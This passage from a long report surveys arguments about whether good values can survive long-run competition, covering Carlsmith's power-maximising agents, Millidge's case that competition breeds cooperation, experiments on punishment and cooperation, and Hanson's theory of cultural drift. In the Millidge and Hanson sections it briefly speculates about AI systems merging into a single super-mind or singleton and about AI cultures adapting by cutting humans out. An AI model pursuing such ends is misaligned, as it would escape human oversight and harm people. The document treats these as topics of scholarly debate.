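The figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their accuracy. A probe that can cross intergalactic space and build copies of itself can surely carry a few more pages of instructions. The more serious difficulty is that speed may consume other resources. Hanson's colonists use everything they have to go faster, and if a civilisation has to burn most of a galaxy to keep up, it loses far more that way than by carrying the right instructions to the next one. Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as doing so increased the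 total they could eventually turn into good lives. They would burn less as the reachable universe filled up, and would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled.

A commenter on Shulman's post listed three other conditions for the plan to work: no probe's goals change in a way that helps it spread, settled systems can hold off attackers with few resources, and somebody builds the probes to spread happiness. Another pointed out that the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. A machine could have that self-control built in, though the objection would be strong if people had to exercise it for billions of years.

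### Races that everyone would rather stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest reply to this line of argument in a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He accepts much of it and expects human labour to become uncompetitive once AI can do the same work, but he distinguishes the people or machines that do the work from the values that direct it. Parents who are bad at fighting can still keep their children safe by hiring a security guard. Similarly, AI systems might compete on behalf of human values long after people have stopped being useful workers.

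Carlsmith argues that good values could be at a disadvantage partly because it may be hard to make AI systems pursue the values people intend. He mainly asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage without this difficulty. He thinks people often conflate two quite different reasons for believing they would.

Competitors can get stuck in a race that all of them would prefer to stop, as in the arms races among Alexander's multipolar traps. Carlsmith counts Hanson's burning of the cosmic commons as such a race when all the colonists want the resources for something. He is fairly optimistic about these races because everyone has a reason to seek an agreement, and better technology may make it easier to understand one another's preferences and make binding promises. He acknowledges that this is hard to do in practice, and the two towns that closed their libraries would also have had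 to trust each other.

### Agents who like the race

The harder case is a rival who doesn't want the race to stop. Carlsmith calls agents that value growth and resources for their own sake "locusts", and this report calls them power-maximising agents. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy lets a civilisation reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would regret the waste, because it wanted to make the galaxy into paperclips. It would gladly agree with the Eudaimonians that neither side should burn galaxies. A power-maximising agent has no other use for the galaxy, so it has nothing to gain from the agreement. If it also enjoys building weapons, it won't want a treaty to limit arms either.

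The Eudaimonians could copy the strategy and burn their galaxies too. They would keep pace, but they could no longer fill the burned galaxies with happy lives. This is the weak point in the strategy-stealing assumption. Two agents can follow the same strategy and gain the same territory, even though only one of them loses something it values by doing so.

In the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, the host illustrates this with a group of gardeners who produce just enough to enjoy life and a group of industrialists who want growth at any cost. If the gardeners lose because they didn't see the danger, their strategy was poor, and they can fix it by building factories until they have secured some land. Carlsmith worries that even if the gardeners do everything right, they may have to use methods they hate, or ask for a compromise from people who know the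 gardeners hate them. Even if both sides reach an agreement, the gardeners bargain from the weaker position.

Real agents will seldom be pure power-maximisers. In the same interview, Carlsmith says he has come to dislike the word "locust" because it makes a civilisation sound like a pest. He now uses it for any agents who value instrumental goods for their own sake in a way that weakens others' bargaining position, which he regards as a matter of degree. Under this broader definition, the problem is more common but probably less severe. For example, an industrialist who loves both growth and opera may accept slower growth in exchange for an opera house.

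Carlsmith also questions whether a world of power-maximising agents would be worthless. Unlike actual locusts, which are short-sighted and build nothing, agents competing for galaxies would need spaceships, advanced science and great intelligence. If any sufficiently capable mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, such a world might contain a lot of consciousness. He is less hopeful about joy or kindness to the weak, and he thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly turn out very badly.

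### Other ways to be at a disadvantage

Power-maximising agents are Carlsmith's clearest example, but the strategy-stealing assumption could fail for more ordinary reasons. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while their rivals may be willing to. The most effective strategy may also be harmful in itself. If the most productive political system exploited its workers, people who care about those workers could copy it only by causing the suffering they wanted to prevent. Carlsmith is not very reassured by the success of liberal societies so far, because a couple of hundred years is a short trial and covers few of the possible systems.

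These cases show that some values can't be postponed. If the monastic order described earlier gave up prayer to grow as fast as its neighbours for a thousand years, and then took up its rule again, it would have abandoned the rule for forty generations, because the rule is about how monks live every day. A promise to be honest can't be postponed either. Strategy-stealing works best for goals about what finally happens to the world's resources, and least well for non-maximising commitments about how to behave in the meantime. Carlsmith notes that the idea comes from a tradition of judging actions by their results, in which postponing good things looks like a small sacrifice.

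Good agents may also want to keep biological humans alive, which gives them more to defend. Human bodies are fragile and need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, so an enemy can threaten them. An agent that cares only about data on well-shielded computers doesn't have this weakness.

Some agents may not care what their successors value. They save the resources that others spend on choosing, checking and correcting successors, and how much they save depends on how hard it is to pass goals on faithfully. Some values may also spread more easily by persuasion than others, whatever their merits.

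Finally, careless agents may move faster. A civilisation that stops to ask whether its plan involves terrible suffering loses time to one that never asks, even if the second would be horrified by the answer. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave launching space probes as an important example. If the first to launch gets the most territory, people who want to think first are at a disadvantage, even though they might have made the best decisions.

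Carlsmith also worries that long competition could change what the competitors value, because agents who come to value power for its own sake may compete slightly better than those who have to keep reminding themselves what the power is for. A charity that spends fifty years building its endowment will hire and promote people who are good at that, and some of them may come to see a large endowment as the goal and not want to spend it when the time comes. Shulman's fixed instructions would prevent this in a simple probe, but perhaps not in a civilisation that keeps learning and designing new minds.

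None of these disadvantages is certain. Carlsmith concedes that he can pick whichever rival would do best against good values, and that a claim about every possible rival is very demanding. Rivals may also have taboos and dependants. Competitiveness depends on the setting, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. Carlsmith still thinks the assumption may well fail in important ways, and that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, although he finds the control this would require frightening.

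### When a small disadvantage matters

Suppose Carlsmith is right that good values carry some disadvantage, but the disadvantage is small. Two invented examples show that the total loss depends on how the disadvantage accumulates.

In the first case, two groups begin with equal resources. One grows by 5.0% per period and the other by 4.9%, perhaps because it spends a little on its members' welfare. After t periods, the ratio of the faster group's resources to the slower group's is (1.05 ÷ 1.049)ᵗ. The faster group has about 52% of the total after 100 periods, 72% after 1,000, and more than 99% after 5,000.

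However, a small difference in growth rates becomes overwhelming only after an enormous amount of growth. The faster group's resources would have to increase by a factor of more than a billion trillion in the first 1,000 periods. If both groups ran out of room once the faster one had grown a billionfold, after about 425 periods, the split would be only 60 to 40.

In the second example, two civilisations start from the same place and expand into opposite halves of the sky, and each can defend whatever it reaches first. One is 1% faster. The volume each claims grows with the cube of the distance it has travelled, so the faster one claims 1.01³, or about 1.03, times as much as its rival, which is 50.7% of the total. The split stays the same however long they travel, because an advantage in speed doesn't compound.

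The slower civilisation, the Eudaimonians, doesn't need to copy its rival here. If the extra 1% of speed comes from burning galaxies, the Eudaimonians can leave theirs unburned, accept about 3% less space than the power-maximising agents, and use everything in the space they reach for happy lives. Carlsmith's dilemma becomes serious when both sides are heading for the same galaxies. Over ten billion light-years, a 1% speed advantage becomes a lead of about a hundred million light-years, which the faster side could use to cut the slower one off.

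The result also depends on how easily groups can defend what they have settled. If attackers can easily take it, competition continues after expansion ends. The stronger side can keep increasing its share by conquering the weaker, so a small difference in strength can compound as it did in the first example. A rival who likes weapons would have no reason to let the Eudaimonians disarm, so they would have to keep putting resources into weapons.

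There is a reasonable case that defence would be easier in space, because everything is far apart and hard to reach. Whoever arrives first might be able to hold a star system with a small fraction of its resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave defence about an 80% chance of having the advantage, and so estimated that unrestrained competition with power-maximising agents would lose about 20% of the future's value. These are guesses about technology nobody has built, and the same commenter acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets.

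The commenter also warned that defending territory might not protect against vacuum decay, a possibility some physicists take seriously. In vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space would spread outward at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could set it off deliberately, the Eudaimonians could lose everything even if they matched their rivals' growth and held all their borders.

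## The case that competition itself favours cooperative values

Bostrom and Shulman both treat good values as a disadvantage in a long competition, though they disagree about how large the disadvantage would be. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks this overlooks where those values came from. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he argues that harsh competition produced human kindness and fairness, and that competition among many AI systems might produce something similar.

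### Why one winner doesn't take everything

Millidge responds to a claim he finds in Alexander's essay, that agents who multiply until resources run out will all become identical maximisers of growth. Plankton live under such pressure, competing for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has displaced the rest.

Millidge gives four reasons. Extra resources and abilities usually bring diminishing returns, so a leader doesn't keep pulling further ahead. Organisms have limited energy and can't use the same energy for both speed and armour, so specialists do well. Each species also creates openings for others, as a tree does for the birds that nest in it. Finally, once a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which shrinks its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and here it favours rare species. Millidge compares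 it to politics, where everyone bands together against a player who seems about to take over.

Selection that favours rare types could protect a value that slows growth, as an invented example shows. In the earlier illustration, cautious groups always grew 2% more slowly than their rivals, and they dwindled. Suppose instead that either type grows 2% faster than the other when it is very rare and 2% slower when it is nearly universal, with a steady change in between. The two types then settle at half the population each. If caution also slows growth by a fixed 1%, cautious groups settle at a quarter of the population. If it slows growth by a fixed 2% or more, they die out. So this kind of selection can preserve a value only when being rare adds more to growth than the value takes away.

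Diversity is also not enough to answer Bostrom, because his economy of unconscious specialists would be rich and intricate too. Plankton come in many kinds, but Millidge grants that they presumably have no values, and that selection has in a sense made all of them maximisers of reproduction.

### How kindness could pay

Humans better support Millidge's argument. Our ancestors evolved under the same kind of competition, and it produced people who love their friends. He concludes that any model in which such competition destroys all values must be wrong somewhere.

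Millidge thinks each of our basic social drives had a use. Friends help each other through bad times. Anger makes people punish those who break agreements, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful to need agreements. Play and curiosity lead animals to explore. Human cultures then turned these drives into ideas that parents and teachers could pass on, such as duty, justice and, much later, liberalism, which lets people who disagree about religion or politics work together. He says that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and he suspects that a society of AI systems might discover similar principles.

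Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, uses two equally skilled foragers to show how sharing can benefit both. One comes home with more food than she can use and the other with nothing. The extra food is worth little to the first but saves the second one's life. When their luck reverses, the second can return the favour, whereas a forager who never shared would starve. Vallstrom expects evolving AI systems to face the same pressure to cooperate, and to have little reason to colonise whole galaxies, because more resources would add little to their lives.

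The second prediction is much weaker than the first. Extra food has diminishing returns for someone who only wants to eat it, but not for someone who can turn it into more offspring or spacecraft. A few such colonists are enough to produce Hanson's frontier, and Carlsmith's power-maximising agents always want more resources.

Even if competition reliably produces social drives, they need not resemble ours. A commenter on Millidge's talk suggested that evolution could have given tool-using omnivores social instincts as different from human ones as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

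### Six conditions

Millidge doesn't think cooperative values evolve everywhere. He expects them when:

- Agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They have something to gain from one another, as in trade. Two agents who want exactly opposite things have nothing to cooperate about.
- Cheating is possible, so they need ways to prevent it. Many human values serve this purpose and would have no use in a world where nobody could cheat.
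- They meet repeatedly, remember what others did, and have reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to negotiate.
- They can't work out the best action every time, so they rely on rules such as "thou shalt not steal".

An example illustrates the fourth condition. Two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal. If one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the victim nothing, and if both cheat, they gain 1 each. In a single deal, a trader gains more by cheating, whatever the other does. Suppose, however, that after each deal there is a probability p of another, and that a trader who has been cheated never deals honestly with that partner again. Continued honesty by both then yields each trader an expected total of 3 ÷ (1 − p), while cheating an honest partner at once yields 5 + p ÷ (1 − p). Honesty yields more whenever p is above one half.

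### Competition between groups

When only two people trade, each can punish the other by refusing to deal honestly. In a large group, someone who dodges taxes or stays home from a war may lose nothing, because everyone else keeps the group going. Free riders should therefore become more common within every group, even if groups with fewer of them do better.

These two effects can work in opposite directions. For example, one group of 100 might have 80 cooperators and another group of 100 might have 20. In the first, free riders grow by 100% and cooperators by 90%. In the second, free riders grow by 20% and cooperators by 10%. The share of cooperators falls in both groups, from 80% to 79% and from 20% to 19%. Yet it rises from 50% to 56% across the whole population, because the more cooperative group has grown more. This can't go on forever, since free riders keep gaining share inside the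 first group until it loses its advantage.

Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd, Joseph Henrich and others think culture can stop that decline. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) describes their theory in two steps. First, people copy the majority or prestigious people and punish rule-breakers, which keeps behaviour stable within each group. Competition between groups then favours those whose customs work best. Genes can't easily play the same role, because migrants bring their genes with them and soon blur the genetic differences between groups. Migrants can, however, adopt the customs of their new home.

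Competition can favour cooperative values without groups destroying each other. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of fishing gangs that see radio antennas on their neighbours' boats and copy them. Gangs can't see their neighbours' bookkeeping, but good bookkeeping may still spread if the gangs without it fail.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested the theory among herders in northern Kenya, who compete for pasture and water and sometimes raid each other's cattle. They asked 759 people from four ethnic groups about 49 social norms and 16 imaginary situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger. Differences between any two of the groups accounted for between 9% and 22% of the variation in norms. Most estimates of the genetic variation between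 populations are considerably lower. The highest figure was 0.2% in one study they cite, which covered 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. People were also much more willing to cooperate with groups whose norms resembled their own. When the share of norm variation between two groups rose from 5% to 15%, the predicted chance that someone would endorse cooperation fell by nearly half.

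This fits the theory but isn't conclusive. Groups that lived further apart also differed more in their norms, with a correlation of 0.93, so it is hard to separate the effects of culture and distance. Handley and Mathew reply that norms about raiding predicted cooperation best and were the least closely tied to distance. In one exception, the Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu, a stronger neighbour, than with another Rendille clan, perhaps because they had decided that they needed the Samburu's friendship.

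Smith accepts that cultural groups compete, but thinks people often judge and reshape their group's rules to suit themselves instead of following them blindly. Rules reshaped this way may still help the group, because its members usually do well when the group does. *Why humans might help strangers* adds that in some models a tendency to copy the majority makes helping less likely to evolve.

Competition between groups also does not favour kindness to everyone. Among the Turkana, another of the four Kenyan groups, warriors beat and fine their own age mates for cowardice in cattle raids. These punishments enforce cooperation among the warriors, but that cooperation harms the people they raid.

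### Would people choose a group that punishes?

Punishment seems to be important for cooperation, but it uses up resources and is unpleasant, so people who can leave might move to a more lenient group. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in an experiment they published in 2006. Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007) describes the experiment in detail.

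The 84 participants played anonymously in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, they chose between a community that allowed punishment and reward and one that allowed neither. Each then received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into their community's common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. If everyone gave everything, each member got back 32 units, but each could do better by keeping the 20 and sharing in what the others gave. Everyone then received another 20 units. In the community with sanctions, members could spend one of these units to take three from another member or to give another member one.

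Only 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions at first. They contributed an average of 12.7 units, against 7.3 in the other community, but spent so much on punishment that they ended the round poorer. From the fifth round on, people who contributed heavily under the threat of punishment earned more than free riders in the other community, and participants moved across. By the last round, 93% had joined the community with sanctions and were giving an average of 19.4 units out of 20, while the few who remained outside gave nothing.

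The result has held up fairly well. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five of the laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64% chose sanctions in the final round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the people who chose sanctions did not clearly earn more. The early reluctance to join was less robust, since participants in all seven laboratories showed no clear initial preference for the community without sanctions. Lo Iacono and colleagues also caution that the prices were arbitrary, and the outcome might have been different if punishing had cost more.

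People may not like plain punishment by peers much, either. In a related experiment, reported in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, participants could also choose communities that first tried to agree on what members should contribute, or that elected a judge to do the punishing. They universally rejected plain peer punishment in favour of these.

The evidence that participants' values changed is mixed. In 27% of moves into the community with sanctions, the person switched from giving nothing to giving everything, which looks more like a response to new rules than a change in values. However, 63% of participants began punishing free riders as soon as they moved, although each would have earned more by leaving that to others. This is some evidence that they cared about the rule itself, or at least wanted to do what the others did. By the end, hardly anyone needed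 punishing, so those who punished earned less than 2% below those who only contributed.

The experiment is also relevant to Millidge's conditions. Participants couldn't talk to each other or recognise anyone from one round to the next, so cooperation can last without communication or personal reputations. But they had equal power, and nobody was too rich for the others to punish.

### Policing inside a body or a colony

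Policing can be much more severe than a fine. In many ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* explains that other workers may remove these eggs or attack workers whose ovaries are developing. Major evolutionary transitions require conflict within the group to be moderated, and the paper describes such policing as one of the mechanisms that do this.

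Biologists used to explain why worker insects remove other workers' eggs mainly by relatedness: a worker benefits if she is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports evidence that workers also do it because it makes the colony more efficient. Neither explanation is complete. According to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, workers of one Florida ant remove each other's eggs in large colonies but not in small new ones, even though they are equally related in both and a worker's reproduction would do the most damage in a new colony. Workers in new colonies seem not to reproduce anyway, so there may be little to police.

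Millidge thinks AI systems could go through a similar transition. Human empires stop growing partly because a pharaoh has to send a general to conquer new land, and the general may decide to take power himself. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Many minds might then merge into something like a single organism, as cells once did. This organism would still need defences against what Millidge calls "mind cancer", in which members start reproducing for their own benefit.

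He hopes such a super-mind would have fairly good values, because minds with different goals would join only if it offered something they could all accept. This assumes they are free to refuse. He also concedes that it might absorb everyone and become a singleton, leaving no competitor to keep it in check. Ant colonies are only partly encouraging as an example of belonging to a larger whole, since most of their members have given up reproducing, some under threat.

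### Cooperation without caring

Millidge doubts that AI systems would meet his conditions. Some might be far more powerful than others, though he points out that an AI stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them combined. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers would have less to trade than two people with many different wants. If AI systems could read each other's minds, cheating might become impossible, and if they could merge, they might not need to bargain. They might also be clever enough to calculate when cheating would benefit them, and so not need general rules against it.

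Several of these possibilities would lead to more cooperation. Perfect monitoring would make AI systems more reliable partners than people, but it would also remove much of the need for honesty as a value. Millidge's argument is therefore compatible with a future that has much more cooperation than today and almost nothing that a moral philosopher would call a value.

A commenter's main objection to the talk was that competition among capable agents rewards useful friendly behaviour, but not caring about a friend for her own sake. The honest traders in the earlier example don't have to like each other, and if one of them learns that the next deal will be the last, he will cheat. A habit of cooperation wouldn't help much either. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched as soon as someone suggested a better one, and thought an intelligent agent would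 abandon its allies just as easily.

Genuine care could still be an advantage if others could detect it and trusted only those who had it. Researchers have explored this possibility in formal models of the evolution of preferences. But an agent that can inspect its partner's mind may only need to know that the partner will keep the bargain.

A commenter who appears to be Millidge conceded a good deal, agreeing that competition doesn't always produce goodness and claiming only that it can, and that it did in human evolution. Cooperation might be common without including humans or resembling our current values. Another commenter noted that humans learned to cooperate with others of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging. A third said that corporations are useful because they have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations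 would be dead.

Millidge tentatively suggests giving as many AI systems as possible values that overlap with ours, so that they have reason to band together against any that don't share those values. He also suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people could take part in the AI systems' society. One commenter was surprised by the second proposal because they expected people to be dead before the interesting cooperation began.

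## The case that weak selection lets cultures drift into decline

Millidge credits competition with producing human kindness and fairness, and Hanson credits it with most of what sets humans apart from other animals. Hanson worries that our cultures no longer get enough of it. In the blog posts listed in his *My Culture Posts*, including about fifty from January 2024 to February 2025, he argues that norms and values keep changing while hardly anything removes the harmful changes, so our culture gradually gets worse at sustaining itself. He calls such a culture maladaptive. The term refers only to whether a culture will last, so a maladaptive culture could still be just and pleasant to live in.

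### Four changes since the peasant village

In *Our Big Oops* (2025), Hanson compares cultural change to driving. A driver can keep a car on the road if the speed is moderate, the road is fairly straight and the steering responds quickly, but if enough of these get worse, the car will crash. He thinks conditions for culture were good three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, mostly independent of each other and reluctant to change. Many still went wrong, but they lived close to subsistence and faced frequent wars, famines and epidemics, so neighbours soon replaced those that made many mistakes. Useful customs could spread even if nobody knew why they were useful.

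Hanson thinks four things have changed:

- Variety has collapsed. Nations absorbed the peasant cultures, leaving a few hundred, and elites around the world now largely share a single culture.
- Selection has weakened. Thanks to health, wealth and peace, cultures hardly ever die. The main pressure left is that some have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.
- The environment changes faster. The human population once took about a thousand years to double, whereas the world economy now doubles in under twenty, so customs go out of date sooner.
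- Cultures change more from within. People admire activists who overturn old norms, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the culture will survive.

An invented example shows how these changes could combine. Suppose that in each generation 1% of healthy cultures pick up a harmful norm, that no culture ever loses one, and that having one leaves a culture with 20% fewer successors. As in the earlier illustration, the share of cultures with harmful norms settles where conversion balances selection, at 0.01 ÷ 0.20, or 5%. If peace and wealth cut the disadvantage to 2%, the share settles at 50%. If activism or a changing environment then doubles the rate at which norms become harmful, every culture ends up with one. The example assumes many cultures. If there were only one, no healthier neighbour could replace it, however harmful its norms.

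The claim about variety is the easiest to dispute, since China, Iran and the United States do not seem to share a culture. When the host of The Jim Rutt Show suggested that even the United States contains two evenly balanced cultures, Hanson replied that they are balanced in elections but not in the media, universities, law or government agencies. He also thinks people who say they welcome other cultures mostly mean the food, clothes and holidays, and are much less tolerant of different values on family or gender. He may be right about elites, but that would make his monoculture narrower than the word suggests.

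Hanson's theory also requires selection among whole cultures to have been strong in the past. Lewontin's doubts about selection on whole groups apply here. The later work on Kenyan herders is more favourable to the theory, but it does not show that selection was strong enough to keep most cultures healthy. A commenter on one of Hanson's essays asked whether an ancient Babylonian should have been just as worried as Hanson is. Hanson has to say no, because a Babylonian culture that went wrong had many neighbours that could replace it.

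### Why the deepest values are the hardest to correct

Hanson excludes technology and business practices from his claim about drift. He thinks they are improving at record rates because people can try a new machine or accounting method without waiting for everyone else. *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) gives the example of fishing, where someone who wants to catch more fish can see who catches the most and copy what they do.

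When everyone in a society punishes people who break a norm, breaking it won't become common, even if the people who broke it would otherwise do better. A couple, for example, can't find out on their own what would happen if their whole country had different rules about marriage. Selection can improve such norms only if there are many separate societies with different norms and some of those societies fail.

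The results of changing shared values also take a long time to appear. In *Beware Shared Basic Value Changes* (2025), Hanson gives the example of an army, which fires many shots in each battle and fights many battles in each war, so it can learn much more about shooting than about winning wars. People similarly learn more about giving parties than about choosing a career, and least of all about how a large community should live over several generations. Hanson concludes that the values a society shares most widely should change most slowly. If the environment is changing quickly, these values should also become simpler, so that they work in a wider range of conditions. He instead sees rapid change in values about work, family and death, with far too little evidence that the new values work better.

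Hanson argues in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that abstract values make drift worse. Modern people are less willing to follow a ritual without knowing its purpose, and prefer general ideals. This makes sense when specific habits quickly go out of date, but nobody can copy an ideal directly. A girl who sees her father take soup to a sick neighbour might learn to be generous, to look after neighbours, or to keep up appearances. Such errors would partly cancel out if everyone learned from different examples, but many people learn from the same films and famous events, so they can all go wrong in the same direction. In the terms of the Price equation, Hanson thinks the selection term for shared values has shrunk while the transmission term has grown.

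Hanson's small-scale evidence comes from companies. On The Jim Rutt Show, he points out that managers can fire almost anyone and stand to make a lot of money by keeping their company's culture healthy, yet company cultures usually decay. Industries keep improving because better companies replace the ones that decay. The host, Jim Rutt, had turned two companies around, and at one of them only 10 of the original 110 employees remained after a year. Rutt guessed that about a third of turnarounds succeed, and Hanson suspected the figure was lower.

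If managers with so much power mostly fail, national leaders seem unlikely to do better. But Rutt and Hanson both noted that most companies that survive their first ten years have been unusually good or unusually lucky. The lucky ones would probably get worse even if nothing were wrong with how cultures change.

### The forecast

Hanson sees falling fertility as the main symptom of drift. He thinks drift may also explain rising mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated laws, and excessive spending on education and medicine, though he is less sure of these. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small, insular religious groups, such as the Amish and Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews, would meanwhile keep growing. They have been doubling about every twenty years, which he says is as fast as the early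 Christians grew as they took over the Roman Empire. A group of one million doubling at this rate would reach ten billion in about 266 years.

Hanson expects that once such groups dominated the world, they would become rich and peaceful, merge into a new monoculture and start to drift too. In his view, civilisations may therefore rise and fall repeatedly over the long run, without any one set of values prevailing permanently.

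The forecast requires these groups to maintain high birth rates and retain most of their children for about ten generations. It also requires innovation to collapse. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a blogger who interviewed Hanson and accepts much of his thesis, calls this the weakest part of the argument. The essay explains that Hanson relies on economic models in which innovation depends on the number of people, especially one by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his results "are not a forecast."

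Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose work on cultural evolution Hanson builds on, disagree with him here. They think schools and scientific institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Boyd said that ten billion is a lot of people and that he would worry more about 100,000. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics. A shrinking population would probably slow innovation, but slower innovation is very different from centuries with almost none.

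### Is it really drift?

Many of the changes that worry Hanson, such as smaller families and less religion, have a direction, so they are not neutral drift. He accepts this, and uses "cultural drift" to mean any change that is neither an evolved response to circumstances nor a result of selection. Some of this drift may be predictable. Hanson thinks farming societies once needed strict norms to make people work hard, fight and obey, and that people are now returning to habits more like those of foragers, with more leisure and travel and less self-control.

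This answers the complaint about the word, but it makes the diagnosis less clear. People might welcome a correction if their values were changing at random. But if they are returning to habits that suit them better, correcting them would push them back into a way of life they left as soon as they could afford to.

Old values may not fit new conditions. A commenter on *Beware Shared Basic Value Changes* argued that medieval norms suited people who were poor, uneducated and isolated, and that anyone who despised literacy today would be unemployable. Hanson agrees that old norms can stop working, and a fast-changing environment is one of his four causes. But doubts about the old norms don't show that the particular new ones are any better. He also allows that some modern changes could be evolved responses to wealth or crowding, which would be less worrying. But our ancestors never experienced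 wealth like ours, so a response that served them well could now do harm.

### Could the changes be moral progress?

A commenter on *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asked whether drift might be good. People in 1500 would have been horrified to learn that women would vote and that a black man would be president of the United States, and the commenter questioned whether our own horror at the values of 2500 would deserve any more respect. The book *Moral Teleology* goes further, arguing that certain mechanisms consistently drive societies towards moral improvement.

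Hanson doubts that reasoning is behind most changes in values. As he reads the research on cultural evolution, humans learned to copy each other before they learned to reason well, and they still often use reason to justify choices made in other ways. He thinks people in a culture use reason to settle the questions it helps them judge well, and copy each other on the rest. Shared norms are among the hardest things to judge, so he expects reason to have little control over them. New values may feel morally right, but he sees no grounds for thinking that this feeling reflects what a society needs to survive.

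His reply is a good objection to the view that moral reasoning keeps a society adaptive, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the new values are morally better. A society that abolished slavery for excellent reasons would have made moral progress, but it would still be maladaptive if it then shrank because its members had too few children.

### Does low fertility show that culture is failing?

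A commenter on *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* thought falling fertility was an odd choice of symptom, because its causes are mainly economic. Women can now earn as much as men, children contribute less to the family income, and fewer children die. The commenter added that Japan didn't reduce its birth rate just to copy the West.

Economic causes can't fully explain falling fertility, since the Amish live in one of the world's richest countries and still have large families. Their culture must affect how they respond to incentives. But if economic change explains most of the decline elsewhere, we can learn little from that decline about activists or elite fashions. The decline would show that cultures have been slow to adapt to new conditions, which is only part of what Hanson claims.

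### Bad for whom?

In a 2024 talk at the Manifest conference, Hanson asked his audience to look at their culture from the outside. A forum post, *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, objects that nothing seems wrong from the outside, since selection is working as it should if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children. The losses Hanson mentions, such as centuries without much innovation and a less liberal world, are bad only by the standards of people inside the culture. The post asks why he doesn't just say that liberal societies are having too few children and that he would be sorry to see them go.

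In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson answers that survival matters to anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants, because "maladaptive lineages go away." This is a good reason for people with very long-term goals to care about survival, though people who care mainly about those alive now can reasonably ignore it. The argument may not help liberals much either if a liberal culture could survive only by giving up its liberal norms about family life, since its descendants would not live as its members had wanted. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes a similar circularity in Hanson's thinking and suggests a more modest alternative for some values. For example, people who worry that the habit of seeking truth would be lost in a future dark age could build something like monasteries to preserve it.

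### Would AI escape the problem?

Hanson's view of AI has shifted. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* (August 2024), he judged that developing human-level AI or uploads was the most likely way to fix cultural drift, because their numbers could grow so fast in a competitive economy that selection would become strong again. But he thought the world had only about seventy years' worth of innovation left and would probably not develop either before that ran out.

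Six months later, in *Our Big Oops*, he added that AI systems would increase selection on culture only if they were free to develop their own cultures independently of humans. If they took on human culture, they would presumably inherit its problems. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he was "a bit more optimistic", because people who hate the idea of letting markets run human life seem more willing to let markets run AI. He thought this could fail if people loved AI systems enough to protect them from competition, or feared them enough to force them to share human values. In *The End of Culture* (July 2026), he suggested that drift might end soon after AI systems replace people throughout the economy.

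A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want AI cultures to be more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The commenter also pointed out that "adaptive" can describe a culture that spreads, a culture whose members have many children, or an AI system that earns enough for its owners to run more copies. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the others. AI companies could develop vigorous cultures of their own while human culture kept drifting, or while humans disappeared.

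For humans, Hanson now favours deliberate steering. He thinks a return to poverty and war would be terrible, and that splitting the world into many isolated societies is infeasible. His favourite proposal, in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, is a system of government in which citizens choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. Perhaps 30% of the weight among these goals would go to a sacred goal that a collapsing civilisation would fail to reach, such as having a million people live in space as early as possible. He hopes people would make sacrifices for a sacred goal that they would refuse for an ordinary one. The markets would still face the problem he finds in moral reasoning, since few societies have tried such policies and the results take generations to appear.

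Hanson would also let markets run more of human life. He blames the short-sightedness that critics see in capitalism on the law, which bans foundations that exist only to reinvest their money. Without the ban, he thinks, such foundations would grow until they pushed interest rates down to the growth rate of the economy, and investors would then care much more about the distant future. This is close to Christiano's argument about patience, but Hanson thinks a legal barrier has been holding patient investors back.

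### Too much competition or too little

Hanson hopes that competition among fast-multiplying AI minds could make cultures adaptive again, but Bostrom fears that much the same competition could crowd out hobbies and leisure.

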